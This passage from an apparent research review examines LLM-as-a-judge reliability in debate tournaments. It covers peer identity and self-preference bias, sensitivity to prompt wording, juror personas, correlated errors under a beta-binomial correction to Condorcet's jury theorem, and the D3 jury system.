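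The theory separates the effect of the label from the agent's confidence in each answer. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on a peer's. After rereading the labeled answers, it adds 1 to its own and 4 to the peer's because it trusts peers more. The weights are now 4 and 6, so it picks its own answer 40% of the time and the peer's 60%. The gap, peer minus own, is 0.2. Without labels, it might add 2.5 to each, which gives weights of 5.5 and 4.5 and a gap of −0.1. The difference between the two gaps, 0.3, is the *identity bias coefficient*. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, the gap is 0.608 with labels and 0.024 without, so the coefficient is 0.584.

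That is a very large effect, but it doesn't carry over directly to a jury. A juror that votes once and alone has no earlier answer to defend or abandon. The result is more relevant to jurors that discuss a debate and see each other's votes. The labels also showed only whose answer it was, without naming a model or company.

In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) tested the use of real model names in TRUST, a system for rating political statements. Dietrich works on the TRUST project. Three models score each statement from a critical, a balanced and a charitable standpoint, and a fixed rule combines the scores. If the scores differ enough, each model sees the other two models' scores, reasons and names, and may revise its own scores. Dietrich adapted Choi and colleagues' coefficient to measure how far revised scores moved towards the other models' average.

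The experiment used four line-ups of models and 30 statements, each run five times per condition. Dietrich compared debates with visible names to debates that hid names only in the second round and debates that also hid the name of the model that had checked the facts beforehand. The second and third columns below come from two runs of the same set-up with all names visible. The last two columns show how much more the models moved towards each other with visible names than with hidden ones.

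| Line-up | Movement, names visible, first run | Movement, names visible, second run | Effect of names in round two | Effect of names everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.239 | −0.009 | +0.030 |
| All Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.407 | 0.469 | −0.018 | +0.037 |
| All GPT-5.2 | 0.644 | 0.653 | +0.003 | +0.087 |
| One of each | 0.354 | 0.391 | +0.003 | −0.031 |

Dietrich concludes that names in the two places have opposite effects that cancel out, so hiding names in only one place can make a system look unbiased when it isn't. But none of the effects reached statistical significance. For the Gemini and mixed line-ups, repeating the experiment with names visible changed the result more than hiding all the names did. Only the all-GPT result of 0.087 is clearly larger than the difference between its two runs with visible names.

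The differences between models were far larger. GPT-5.2 moved towards the others almost three times as far as Claude did, whether or not names were shown. Dietrich also recommends mixed line-ups as more robust, although the mixed line-up moved further than the all-Claude one. None of the models in TRUST picks the winner of a debate, so the test is weak evidence of how much a visible name would sway a juror.

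### Could same-family jurors be harmless?

In a panel of three, a juror's vote decides the verdict only when the other two disagree. Suppose self-preference raises a juror's chance of voting for a debater from 50% to 60%, about the size of the effect Katoch and colleagues estimated for GPT-4. If the other two jurors agree in 70% of debates, as the average pair did in Prasad and Nguyen's tournament, the debater's chance of winning rises from 50% to 53%, a gain of about 20 Elo points. Detecting this advantage reliably would take about 2,200 debates, and running more debates doesn't average it out because it recurs in every debate with that juror.

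In *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, Baxi (2025) says that jurors did not inflate the scores of models from their own family. Baxi asked nine models about eight concepts, such as natural selection, while giving them less and less of a reference text and slipping in invented facts. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored each answer for accuracy and coherence, and Baxi averaged their scores. Two models related to the jurors ranked low, with GPT-5 seventh and Claude Haiku 4.5 last.

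These ranks don't show that the jurors were impartial. A model can receive a bonus and still come last, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which is also related to a juror, came first. The formula for the final score creates a further problem:

score = (H × R) / (A + 1 − C)

H is the largest share of the reference text that Baxi could remove while accuracy stayed at 0.7 or above, and R is coherence across all amounts of text. A is accuracy in the least coherent answers, and C is coherence in answers that are at least slightly accurate. Because A is in the denominator, a juror that overrates the accuracy of a model's least coherent answers lowers the model's score. GPT-5 had the highest A of the nine models, and its score was 1.000 × 0.690 / (0.982 + 0.310) = 0.534. If its A had been 0.1 lower, its score would have been 0.579 and it would have ranked sixth. Overrating accuracy couldn't have raised GPT-5's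 H, which was already at its maximum.

Comparing the jurors' separate scores would be a real test for self-preference. If Claude Opus 4.1 rated Claude Haiku higher than DeepSeek did, but gave unrelated models about the same scores as DeepSeek, that would suggest bias. Baxi's tables contain only averages, and no people checked the scores. Baxi recommends leaving out same-family jurors in future. The better argument for tolerating them is that one biased vote has a small effect, but that argument weakens as same-family jurors make up more of the panel.

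### Choosing jurors and reporting their votes

Organisers should remove the debaters' names, which takes almost no effort, and any sentence in which a debater mentions its own name or maker. They could also have another model paraphrase both sides to disguise their style, but the paraphrase might weaken a good argument, and a juror related to the paraphrasing model might favour the result for its style rather than its arguments.

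Jurors from companies with no model in the debate avoid the problem of names and most of the problem of family resemblance, and they needn't be weak. If the debaters come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Norman and colleagues' list still includes Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7, which both have a kappa of 0.72 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5.4. The organiser still has to check the jurors' ability, because replacing a slightly biased juror with one that votes at random makes the verdicts worse. Models from different companies can also have similar styles, since developers can train one model on another's output.

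When every major model family takes part in a tournament, no panel is unrelated to all the debaters. Changing the panel for each debate avoids this, but some panels will respond to skill much more strongly than others. Having every juror vote on every debate and publishing each juror's votes is simpler. Readers can then recalculate the ranking without the jurors related to each pair of debaters. For Prasad and Nguyen's jury, in which two of the three juror models also debated, the table would contain only 360 votes.

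If leaving out the related jurors' votes changes the ranking, self-preference is one possible reason, but removing any juror can change a close ranking. Leaving out unrelated jurors in the same way shows how much change to expect from removing jurors alone.

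## Experiments on how the instructions are worded

The W term in the vote model is how much the wording of the instructions favours one debater's way of arguing. An organiser writes at least four pieces of text that can do this: the motion and its burden of proof, the debaters' instructions, the juror's role and criteria, and the format of the juror's answer.

A good juror should change its vote only when a new wording asks for something different, and even then not always. Experiments have found that language models can fail to change their answer when they should, and can change it when the new wording means the same thing.

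### The motion and its burden of proof

The motion determines which arguments count as relevant, and the burden of proof determines who loses when neither side proves its case. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on either in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. They collected questions on which people disagree and had language models answer, judge and debate them. They didn't vary the questions' wording, but their judges' explanations suggest how it could matter.

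One question was whether people should become vegetarian. GPT-4o compared a short case for "yes" with a short case for "no" and chose "yes" all three times. In one explanation, it said the "no" case didn't directly address the question because it recommended a balanced diet with meat. If the question had been whether people should eat a balanced diet that includes meat, the same text would have answered it directly.

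The judges also tended to choose "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. In effect, they placed the burden of proof on whoever claimed that something works. This gives the Opposition an advantage in debates on every motion that claims an uncertain benefit, though the same habit may be sensible in medicine.

These are observations, not controlled comparisons. An organiser could run each motion in a positive and a negative form, and run each form with and without a stated burden of proof. If the jurors simply distrust unproven benefits, the Proposition should do better when the motion denies the benefit. If the Opposition wins with both forms, the jurors probably favour whoever attacks the motion.

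### What the debaters are told

The debaters' instructions affect the transcript that jurors read. Radharapu and colleagues adapted their instructions from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They limited speeches to 100 words and told debaters they would gain points for new arguments and lose points for repetition and made-up facts.

The judge's prompt contains no such scoring rules. The judge has to weigh each side's strengths and weaknesses and choose the answer most likely to be correct, or a tie. In a tournament, a debater that follows its instructions by using its 100 words to add a new argument could lose because the judge would have preferred a fuller defence of the old one.

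The instructions also told debaters to revise their speeches without conceding anything to the other side. Carro and colleagues found that models differ in how well they argue against their own beliefs. A rule against conceding might narrow those differences, and so change the ranking of debaters, without making any model better at finding arguments. Radharapu and colleagues used the rule throughout, so testing this would require the same pairs of models to debate with and without it.

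### The role given to the juror

The main experiment in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* gave the same models different roles. It used ten sets of questions, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste, unsolved scientific problems and political controversies. Five models took part:

- When asked directly, a model could answer yes, no or that the question was debatable.
- As a judge of two texts, it compared short answers for each side, written by another copy of itself, and could call a tie.
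- As a scorer, it graded each answer separately, and equal scores counted as neutral.
- In the debates, two copies argued for three rounds and a third judged the transcript in both orders, again with a tie allowed.

The table shows how often each model was neutral on 100 political and social questions from the website ProCon, the set most like ordinary debate motions.

| Model | Asked directly | Judging two answers | Scoring answers separately | Judging a debate |
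|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0% | 26% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the models' neutrality is partly a facade that disappears when they judge. The figures don't quite show that, because a model can call a question debatable without having to declare a tie between two texts about it. A person can consider free public transport debatable and still find one essay about it better than another.

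A further test with GPT-4o supports this reading. When Radharapu and colleagues replaced the two answers on the ProCon questions with a bare "yes" and "no", the share of ties rose from 18% to 98%. GPT-4o rated both one-word answers as too short to be helpful. The arguments in the full answers therefore probably mattered in many of its other verdicts, though a preference for one stance could still have influenced how it compared those answers.

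They also claim that judges keep to their initial stance whichever models debate. Their evidence is that the share of ties depended mostly on the judge and hardly at all on the debaters. But two sets of debates can have the same share of ties and different winners in the debates that weren't tied. Organisers can more safely conclude that a juror's neutral answer to a direct question doesn't show that it will vote impartially.

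Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, varied a different aspect of the role, whether a model was defending an answer in conversation or comparing two answers. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then paired each answer with a conflicting answer and supporting reasoning from another model. The original answer was correct in about half the pairs. In one condition, the model received the conflicting reasoning as a user's reply. In the other, it saw both answers in a single message and had to choose the more accurate one.

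On average, the models adopted the conflicting answer 56% of the time when it came as a reply and 44% of the time when they compared the two answers side by side. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 36% and 27%, and for Llama 4 Maverick 65% and 41%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, adopting the conflicting answer less often when it came as a reply (38%) than in the side-by-side comparison (46%).

The tone of the reply also mattered. The models gave in 84.5% of the time when the user said, without giving a reason, that the answer "should be" a certain letter, but only 24.1% of the time when a formally worded message asked them to assess the same bare answer. Giving in more often didn't make them more accurate. Kim and Khashabi subtracted the share of correct answers that the models abandoned from the share of wrong answers that they corrected, and got 24.6 points for side-by-side judging, 21.1 for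 a reply with full reasoning and 17.1 for the bare assertion.

The difference between 44% and 56% is about 0.5 in log-odds, or nearly 90 Elo points. An organiser could create such an advantage by accident, for example by entering the Proposition's case as the juror's own earlier answer and the Opposition's case as the user's reply. Putting the whole transcript in one message avoids this. In Hanson's proposed format, the judge states a position and then reads the debaters' responses. This format is closer to Kim and Khashabi's conversation than to their side-by-side comparison.

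But the two conditions differed in more than the user's status. In the conversation, the model could see that the first answer was its own, and the prompt asked it to take its earlier analysis into account. The 12-point gap is therefore the combined effect of these differences. Seeing its own earlier decision can push a model either way, as it did in Suttle and Lillis's one-sided trial.

### Jurors with an assigned background

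Some organisers give each juror a persona so that a panel of similar models will represent different points of view. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) measured how personas affect simulated criminal juries. Its benchmark, JuryBench, contains 500 invented and deliberately controversial cases. Twenty models each played twelve jurors, whose political leanings ranged from strongly conservative (−5) to strongly liberal (+5). Each juror decided every case four times, with and without a statement from each of two different defendants. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although this design should produce 480,000 (500 × 20 × 12 × 4).

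A legal expert rated the severity of each possible charge from 0 (not guilty) to 15. Across the models, conservative jurors generally gave harsher verdicts than neutral ones, who were harsher than liberals. Jurors also tended to be more lenient towards defendants whose backgrounds suited their politics, and in most models this fit significantly affected how they responded to the defendant's statement. All twelve jurors saw the same case and evidence, so a persona alone can change the verdict.

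The statements had less consistent effects. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same after the statement, and the average change ranged from 0.55 points milder (Gemini 3 Flash) to 0.59 points harsher (Qwen3). Some of these changes may be noise, because the models' settings allowed random variation and the comparison did not include a rerun with nothing changed. For Kimi K2 Instruct, 13.7% of verdicts became milder and 14.0% became harsher, which is consistent with random variation.

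JuryBench implies that organisers who choose six persona biographies for a panel are also choosing its politics, and that a new set could reverse a close verdict. The benchmark doesn't show how jurors without personas lean. The profiles stated each juror's politics, so the models may just have acted out the stereotypes they were given. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, statements and profiles, and was also one of the jurors.

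Wu's jurors also had a different task from debate jurors. They read one defendant's plea, with no reply from an opponent, and chose a charge or "not guilty". A debate juror has to compare two advocates, and can vote for the one whose conclusion it rejects. The severity scores therefore can't predict how often a persona would change the winner of a debate.

### The same request in other words

The experiments above changed the juror's task or its information. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) changed only the wording of the instructions. They tested 25 judges on 880 items, with two wordings per item. For example, the judge had to say whether a statement was "factually correct" under one wording and whether it was "accurate" under the other.

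Each judge also received each wording twice, because a model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. The cost of rewording is

agreement between the two wordings − agreement between two runs of the same wording

If a judge agrees with itself on 99% of repeats but on only 94% of reworded prompts, the result is −5 percentage points. Averaged over the judges that were consistent enough to measure, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks:

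| Task | Possible answers | Loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Choosing the better of two responses is closest to a juror's task. A loss of 4.5 points means rewording changes about one extra verdict in 22. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same company, they found convincing evidence of a loss greater than two points only for the first two tasks.

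The effect could be larger in debates, because debates between good debaters are often close, whereas the pairs of responses all had a clear human favourite. But the figure counts changes in both directions, and these can cancel out. If rewording moves five verdicts towards A and five towards B, the ranking stays the same.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied rankings directly in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Claude 3 Opus wrote four paraphrases of each judging prompt, and human annotators checked that they asked for the same evaluation. Five judge models then applied the original and the paraphrases to dialogues, summaries and answers to factual questions. When the prompt was unchanged, the models' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.89. With the paraphrased prompts, it averages 0.40 in the paper's table of results, although the text gives 0.24. Ten human annotators who scored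 texts using the paraphrased instructions had a kappa of 0.80.

They then ranked four models with each version of the prompt on 100 samples per task. The ranking never changed on one set of dialogues. On another set, Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.80, so about 10% of model pairs changed order. For the correctness of factual answers, tau was only 0.18, so about 41% of pairs changed order, compared with 50% for random rankings. GPT-4o ranged from first to third place.

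The result for factual answers may seem surprising, since correctness is less subjective than dialogue quality. Perhaps the four models were almost equally accurate, so a few changed scores could reorder them. Publishing the gaps between the models' scores alongside the ranks would show whether this was so.

Repeating a vote doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two equivalent prompts 20 times each on ten questions, and on several questions the two prompts produced different majority verdicts. An organiser who had used only one prompt would have seen a stable majority and no sign that it depended on the wording.

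### How one clause could favour a side

Rewriting a juror's criteria can also change their meaning. As an illustration, suppose an organiser is choosing between two instructions for the debate on free public transport:

- Vote for the side that argued better.
- Vote for the side that argued better, but reject any case that contains a material factual error.

The added clause applies equally to both sides, but the Proposition has to explain what its plan costs, who benefits and how the city will pay. Suppose the Proposition makes eight checkable claims, the Opposition makes four, and each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 34% for the Proposition (1 − 0.95⁸) and 19% for the Opposition (1 − 0.95⁴).

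A side wins if only its opponent makes an error. If both sides or neither make one, the juror decides on the arguments, and each side has an even chance. Only the Proposition errs in 27% of debates and only the Opposition in 12%, so the two sides split the remaining 60% or so equally. The Opposition therefore wins about 58% of debates, an advantage of about 50 Elo points, even though its claims are no more accurate than the Proposition's.

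*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) used a design that could measure how the wording of instructions affects verdicts in debates. Five judges evaluated each pair of responses under three rubrics: a standard one, a strict one that made any material error grounds for rejection, and one that told them to check the evidence first. They applied each rubric to the pair in both orders. In a jury debate, the organiser would also compare how often each side won under each rubric.

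A clause can only have this effect if jurors follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), not the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, tested whether judges change their verdicts when a criterion is reversed. It took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark for medical advice, and used Mistral-7B to reverse the meaning of the criteria. The conversation and the response stayed the same, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% of verdicts flipped for responses written by Gemma, and 32.2% for those written by Llama.

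Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since a small model wrote them and the researchers describe only a manual spot check, but the failure to flip was too common to dismiss easily. An organiser could spend days refining the rules on unanswered points and evidence, and the jurors might still vote on general impression.

### Ties and confidence scales

Listing a neutral answer among the options can make a model more likely to give one. Radharapu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's open-ended answers with its answers when the prompt offered a neutral option. With that option, the share of neutral answers rose from 78% to 94% on ProCon questions, from 31% to 85% on questions with conflicting evidence on the web, and from 21% to 73% on everyday moral conflicts. GPT-4o was answering questions directly, not judging debates, but a juror that has to name a winner has even less room to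 express doubt.

The rule for counting ties also matters. In an invented set of 100 debates between equally good debaters, a juror sees a clear winner in 40, split equally between the sides, and considers the other 60 close. When it has to choose a winner in the close debates, it picks the Opposition in 40 of them.

| Rule | Opposition's score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The juror must name a winner | 60 |
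| The juror may call a tie, worth half a point to each side | 50 |
| The juror may call a tie, but a tie defeats the motion | 80 |

The juror's views are the same in all three cases. The second rule keeps the juror's lean towards the Opposition out of the score, but then only 40 debates help to distinguish the debaters, so a ranking needs more debates. The third rule places the burden of proof on the Proposition, perhaps without the organiser intending it.

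Scoring the sides separately produces a different kind of tie. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie on 1% of ProCon questions when it compared two answers, but gave them equal scores on 18% when it scored them separately. The models mostly gave high marks, and the winning and losing answers were on average about one point apart, so many of the equal scores may be due to rounding.

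In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), rewording the prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point. If a similar change affected only one side's score in a debate, it could erase a one-point lead or break a tie.

When confidence decides the winner, as it did in Prasad and Nguyen's tournament, the instructions also have to make clear what the confidence scale means. A juror asked for its confidence from 0 to 100 may give the probability that its chosen side deserved to win, which should be at least 50. But it may instead give the margin of victory, such as 40 for a narrow win. Two jurors at 95 would then outweigh four at 40, by 190 to 160. If every figure were at least 50, two jurors couldn't outweigh four. A scale from 50 to 100 with both ends explained would prevent this problem.

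### Whether stronger jurors are steadier

One objection to these findings is that they mostly concern weak judges, and that better models will understand a request however it is phrased. *JudgeSense* offers some support for this. When choosing the better of two responses, Gemini 3.7 Flash changed about 3% of its verdicts after the instructions were reworded and 1% when given the same wording again. Kimi K3 had nearly the same results. Llama 4 Scout changed about 15% after rewording and 6% on repetition, and the small Qwen3 8B changed 23% and 17%.

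*Who Judges the Judge?* also found that agreement with human scores changed little under a second prompt. For 439 of 495 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human score with both prompts or with neither. For the other 56 (11%), it matched with only one of the prompts. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so this result is stronger evidence that average agreement is stable than that individual verdicts are.

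Larger models aren't always steadier, however. On the 1-to-5 coherence ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 changed 26% of its answers after rewording, compared with 21% for the smaller Claude Haiku. Within the Qwen3 family, rewording reduced agreement by 17 points for the 8B model, 20 for the 14B and 27 for the 32B. The larger models lost more partly because they were more consistent when the prompt stayed the same. Total agreement across wordings still rose with size, from 56% to 58% to 70%, and this matters more to an organiser who will use each prompt once.

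Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with GPT-5.1's and found close agreement on factual tasks and little on summaries. They argue that newer models' scores also change with the wording of the prompt, but this comparison doesn't establish that because it only measures how much the two models agree with each other.

When instructions are reworded, the better recent models seem fairly consistent in choosing between two texts, but much less so in giving ratings. A juror that ignores its instructions would also be consistent, so an organiser should check that the verdict stays the same when the instructions are paraphrased and changes when the criterion is reversed.

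### Remedies

Using several paraphrases of the instructions per juror reduces the influence of any one wording. Subasic and colleagues compared scores from different versions of the prompt with human ratings on three datasets. The original prompts had correlations of 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 with the human ratings. Averaging the scores from five versions raised these to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54, while taking the most common score gave only 0.47, 0.44 and 0.44.

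Their best method reached 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55, but it used only items on which more than half of the versions gave the same score. Those items may have been easier. They also didn't compare five paraphrases with five runs of one prompt, so part of the improvement may come from repeated judging.

For yes-or-no tasks, the original prompt matched the consensus of the five versions 94.7% of the time. Collecting five times as many votes from a jury would therefore probably be wasteful. An organiser can instead rotate three wordings among six jurors, so that two jurors use each wording in every debate and every juror uses each wording equally often. This needs no extra votes, and the organiser can calculate a separate ranking for each wording to see how much the rankings differ.

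Publishing all the prompts takes little effort and lets other people find mistakes. Radharapu and colleagues' appendix shows that the debaters' scoring rules are missing from the judge's prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense* after review, partly because one of its supposed paraphrases had reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made judges that answered both wordings correctly look inconsistent.

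Allowing ties is useful when many debates are close, provided the organiser states in advance how ties count. The organiser can avoid losing information by asking each juror to name a winner and then say whether the debate was too close to call. The organiser can then calculate results with and without ties from the same votes.

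## Studies of panels: number of jurors, shared errors and discussion

A panel costs more than a single judge, which organisers usually justify by saying that several jurors can outvote one who makes a mistake, or that jurors who discuss a debate will notice things they each missed alone. Both arguments depend on the jurors making different mistakes.

### The jury theorem and its correction

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical argument for juries in 1785. Suppose an odd number of jurors choose between two verdicts, one of which is correct, and each juror is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above 50%, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. With three jurors, the majority is right with probability

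p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 78.4% of the time (0.343 for all three being right plus 0.441 for exactly two). Five such jurors reach 83.7% and eleven reach 92.2%. Adding jurors lowers accuracy when each is right less than half the time. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority verdict of eleven jurors is right 25% of the time.

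Jurors' errors are independent if knowing that one juror made a mistake doesn't help predict whether another made the same one. Jurors who all read the same transcript rarely meet this condition. For example, if the Opposition in the free transport debate invents a plausible statistic about bus passengers that no juror can check, all of them may believe it.

The error correlation ρ measures how often this happens. Two jurors who are each right with probability p are both wrong with probability

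(1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p)

If two jurors each judge 70% of debates correctly, they are both wrong in 9% of debates when their errors are independent, in 23.7% when the correlation between their errors is 0.7, and in 30% when the correlation is 1.

The *beta-binomial model* corrects Condorcet's calculation for shared errors. Each debate has its own probability q that a juror judges it correctly, which is high for easy debates and low for misleading ones. The jurors vote independently given q, and q varies between debates according to a beta distribution with

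α = ps, β = (1 − p)s, s = 1/ρ − 1

The average of q is p. When ρ is small, s is large and q stays close to p in every debate. When ρ is near 1, q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the jurors tend to be either all correct or all wrong.

For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, s is 0.43, α is 0.30 and β is 0.13. The accuracy of a three-juror majority is the average of 3q² − 2q³. The average of q² is p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.637. Multiplying this by (α + 2)/(s + 2) gives the average of q³, 0.6033. The majority is therefore right with probability 3 × 0.637 − 2 × 0.6033, or about 70.4%, which is less than half a percentage point above a single juror's 70%.

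| Error correlation | Three jurors | Five jurors | Unlimited jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 83.7% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 73.2% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% | 70.6% | 70.8% |

The last column has a ceiling because an unlimited jury is right only in debates where q is above 50%. In the other debates, adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely.

The earlier formula for the effective number of votes, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), gives similar results. Six jurors are worth 3 independent ones at ρ = 0.2, 1.3 at ρ = 0.7 and 1.04 at ρ = 0.95. The vote splits in Prasad and Nguyen's tournament can't be used to estimate ρ, because the debates had no answer key to show whether jurors who agreed were right or shared an error.

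### How strongly jurors err together

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured ρ on pairs of responses where the preferred one was known. They formed juries by asking the same model several times, with settings that let its output vary. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, ρ was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Six votes from a Qwen3 model were therefore equivalent to about 1.03 independent votes, and six from a MiniMax model to about 1.35.

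Larger juries were barely more accurate. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of the LLMBar pairs alone, 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five. If the votes had been independent, accuracy would have been expected to fall slightly, because a single vote was right less than half the time. Across all the single-model juries, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of comparisons. The beta-binomial predictions were typically off by 0.8 and 0.4 points, and never by as much as two.

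These correlations come from repeated votes by one model, which is the least varied panel possible. Yang and colleagues also tried juries of different models, and they too did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. All the jurors had the same prompt, so their shared errors may have come from its wording as well as from similar training.

Yang and colleagues also studied the effect of replacing a judge, comparing Qwen3 models of four sizes and four successive MiniMax releases. On LLMBar, moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. But of 18 steps between neighbouring models, only this one and the same step on Chatbot Arena data remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

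The best judge also depended on the dataset. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar with 90.0%, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena with 74.2%. On PandaLM, the 32B Qwen3 model did slightly worse than the 1.7B one. Replacing a juror with a newer or larger model may therefore change the verdicts without improving them.

Stronger judges were less biased, but some bias remained. Reversing the order of the two responses changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models'. Adding harmless padding to a response affected 54.7% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax models'. If every juror reads the responses in the same order, order bias is one source of shared errors.

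### D3, a debate with a judge and five jurors

Harrasse and colleagues report much larger gains from a panel. Their system, D3, chooses the better of two answers to a question:

1. Advocates argue for each answer and try to persuade.
2. A judge scores each side from 1 to 20 on six criteria, including relevance, accuracy and how well it addresses the opponent's points, and gives feedback.
3. The system compiles an anonymous transcript of the question, answers, arguments, feedback and scores.
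4. Five jurors read the transcript separately, score both answers and explain their scores. Each has a persona: a retired ethics professor, an environmental activist, a business owner, a social worker or a technology entrepreneur.
5. The majority decides, and the judge's total score breaks ties.

D3 has two protocols. In MORE, three advocates per answer write arguments in parallel, the system merges each answer's arguments into one defence, and the judge scores the two defences once. In SAMRE, one advocate per answer argues for up to five rounds, revising its case in response to the judge's feedback and the opponent's last argument. The debate stops early if the scores settle or it reaches its token budget.

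GPT-4-Turbo played every role in the main experiments. The table shows agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench and the average cost per comparison.

| Method | Accuracy | Kappa | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 0.45 | 850 | $0.09 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 0.52 | 2,800 | $0.28 |
| D3 with MORE | 85.1% | 0.58 | 3,050 | $0.31 |
| D3 with SAMRE | 86.3% | 0.60 | 4,650 | $0.47 |

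Results on two other benchmarks followed the same pattern. SAMRE scored 1.2 points higher than MORE but used about 50% more tokens, even though 58% of its debates stopped by the second round. Harrasse and colleagues put SAMRE's cost at 4.65 times that of a single judge, but their token counts imply about 5.5 times. When Llama-3-70B played the roles, a single judge reached 68.3% on 100 questions, ChatEval 73.1% and MORE 73.9%, so MORE's lead over ChatEval was less than one question.

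Harrasse and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the number of jurors. In their breakdown, one juror without a persona was right 72.5% of the time, one with a persona 74.8%, five without personas 81.3% and five with personas 85.1%. They conclude that using several jurors reduces correlated errors, but they did not measure the correlation.

The breakdown is hard to interpret because the single juror's accuracy and kappa are identical to those of the single judge in the main comparison, which read no debate. If the juror read no debate either, the rise from 72.5% to 81.3% combines the effects of the debate and four more jurors. If the juror did read one, the debate made no difference to a single juror's accuracy or kappa.

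The number of jurors probably doesn't fully explain the panel's reported accuracy of 85.1%, because pairs of jurors with different personas agreed 89.5% of the time. If each juror was right 74.8% of the time, that agreement implies an error correlation of about 0.72, and the beta-binomial model predicts an accuracy of only 75% for five of them. Even the most favourable pattern of votes with that agreement could give only about 82%. So the panel's jurors were probably more accurate individually than the single juror in the breakdown, perhaps because the debate helped them, or the figures come from different samples.

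D3's jurors can also share errors because all five see the judge's scores before voting. If the judge scores a bad argument too highly, it can mislead the whole panel. Repeating the vote with the scores removed from the transcript would show how much they affect the jurors' votes.

The paper's proof that longer debates converge on the true difference between two answers assumes that the expected score gap converges on that difference, which is the point in doubt. One of the judge's prompts also includes an instruction to give feedback that will make the scores diverge more in later rounds, so a widening gap may only show that the advocates and judge followed instructions.

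Jurors with personas scored higher than jurors without them on a sample of MT-Bench questions, averaging 85.9% across ten random sets of five personas, against 82.7%. Personas added 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and role play, but only 0.5 on tasks such as coding and mathematics. This suggests that personas help a panel match varied human tastes more than they help it find correct answers. D3's benchmarks record preferences, but in 2026 Carro and colleagues tested panels on debates with known answers.

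### How much disagreement to expect

Pairs of D3's five jurors agree 89.5% of the time, but if every juror names a winner, about 18% to 26% of verdicts aren't unanimous. Five jurors form ten pairs, of which about one disagrees in an average case. A 4–1 split has four disagreeing pairs and a 3–2 split has six, so the disagreements are concentrated in a minority of cases.

Good jurors whose errors are independent would disagree even more often. Six such jurors, each right 90% of the time, would be unanimous in only 53% of debates, because one mistake breaks unanimity. Six copies of a weak juror may be unanimous nearly every time. An organiser who chooses a panel for its unanimity could therefore end up with the panel that shares the most errors.

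Human judges also disagree with each other. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, different graduate students judged the same pairs of answers in opposite orders, and their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the pairs in an easy set and 33.2% in a hard one.

### When jurors discuss the debate

D3's jurors vote without talking to each other. Auto-Arena, a 2024 system, was an early attempt to combine a debate with a jury that deliberates. One model wrote questions, two candidate models answered them and criticised each other's answers, and a committee of models discussed the exchange before deciding which candidate had won.

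Discussion could correct errors, since a juror who spots an invented statistic can warn the others. It can also spread errors, because jurors who read each other's opinions no longer judge independently.

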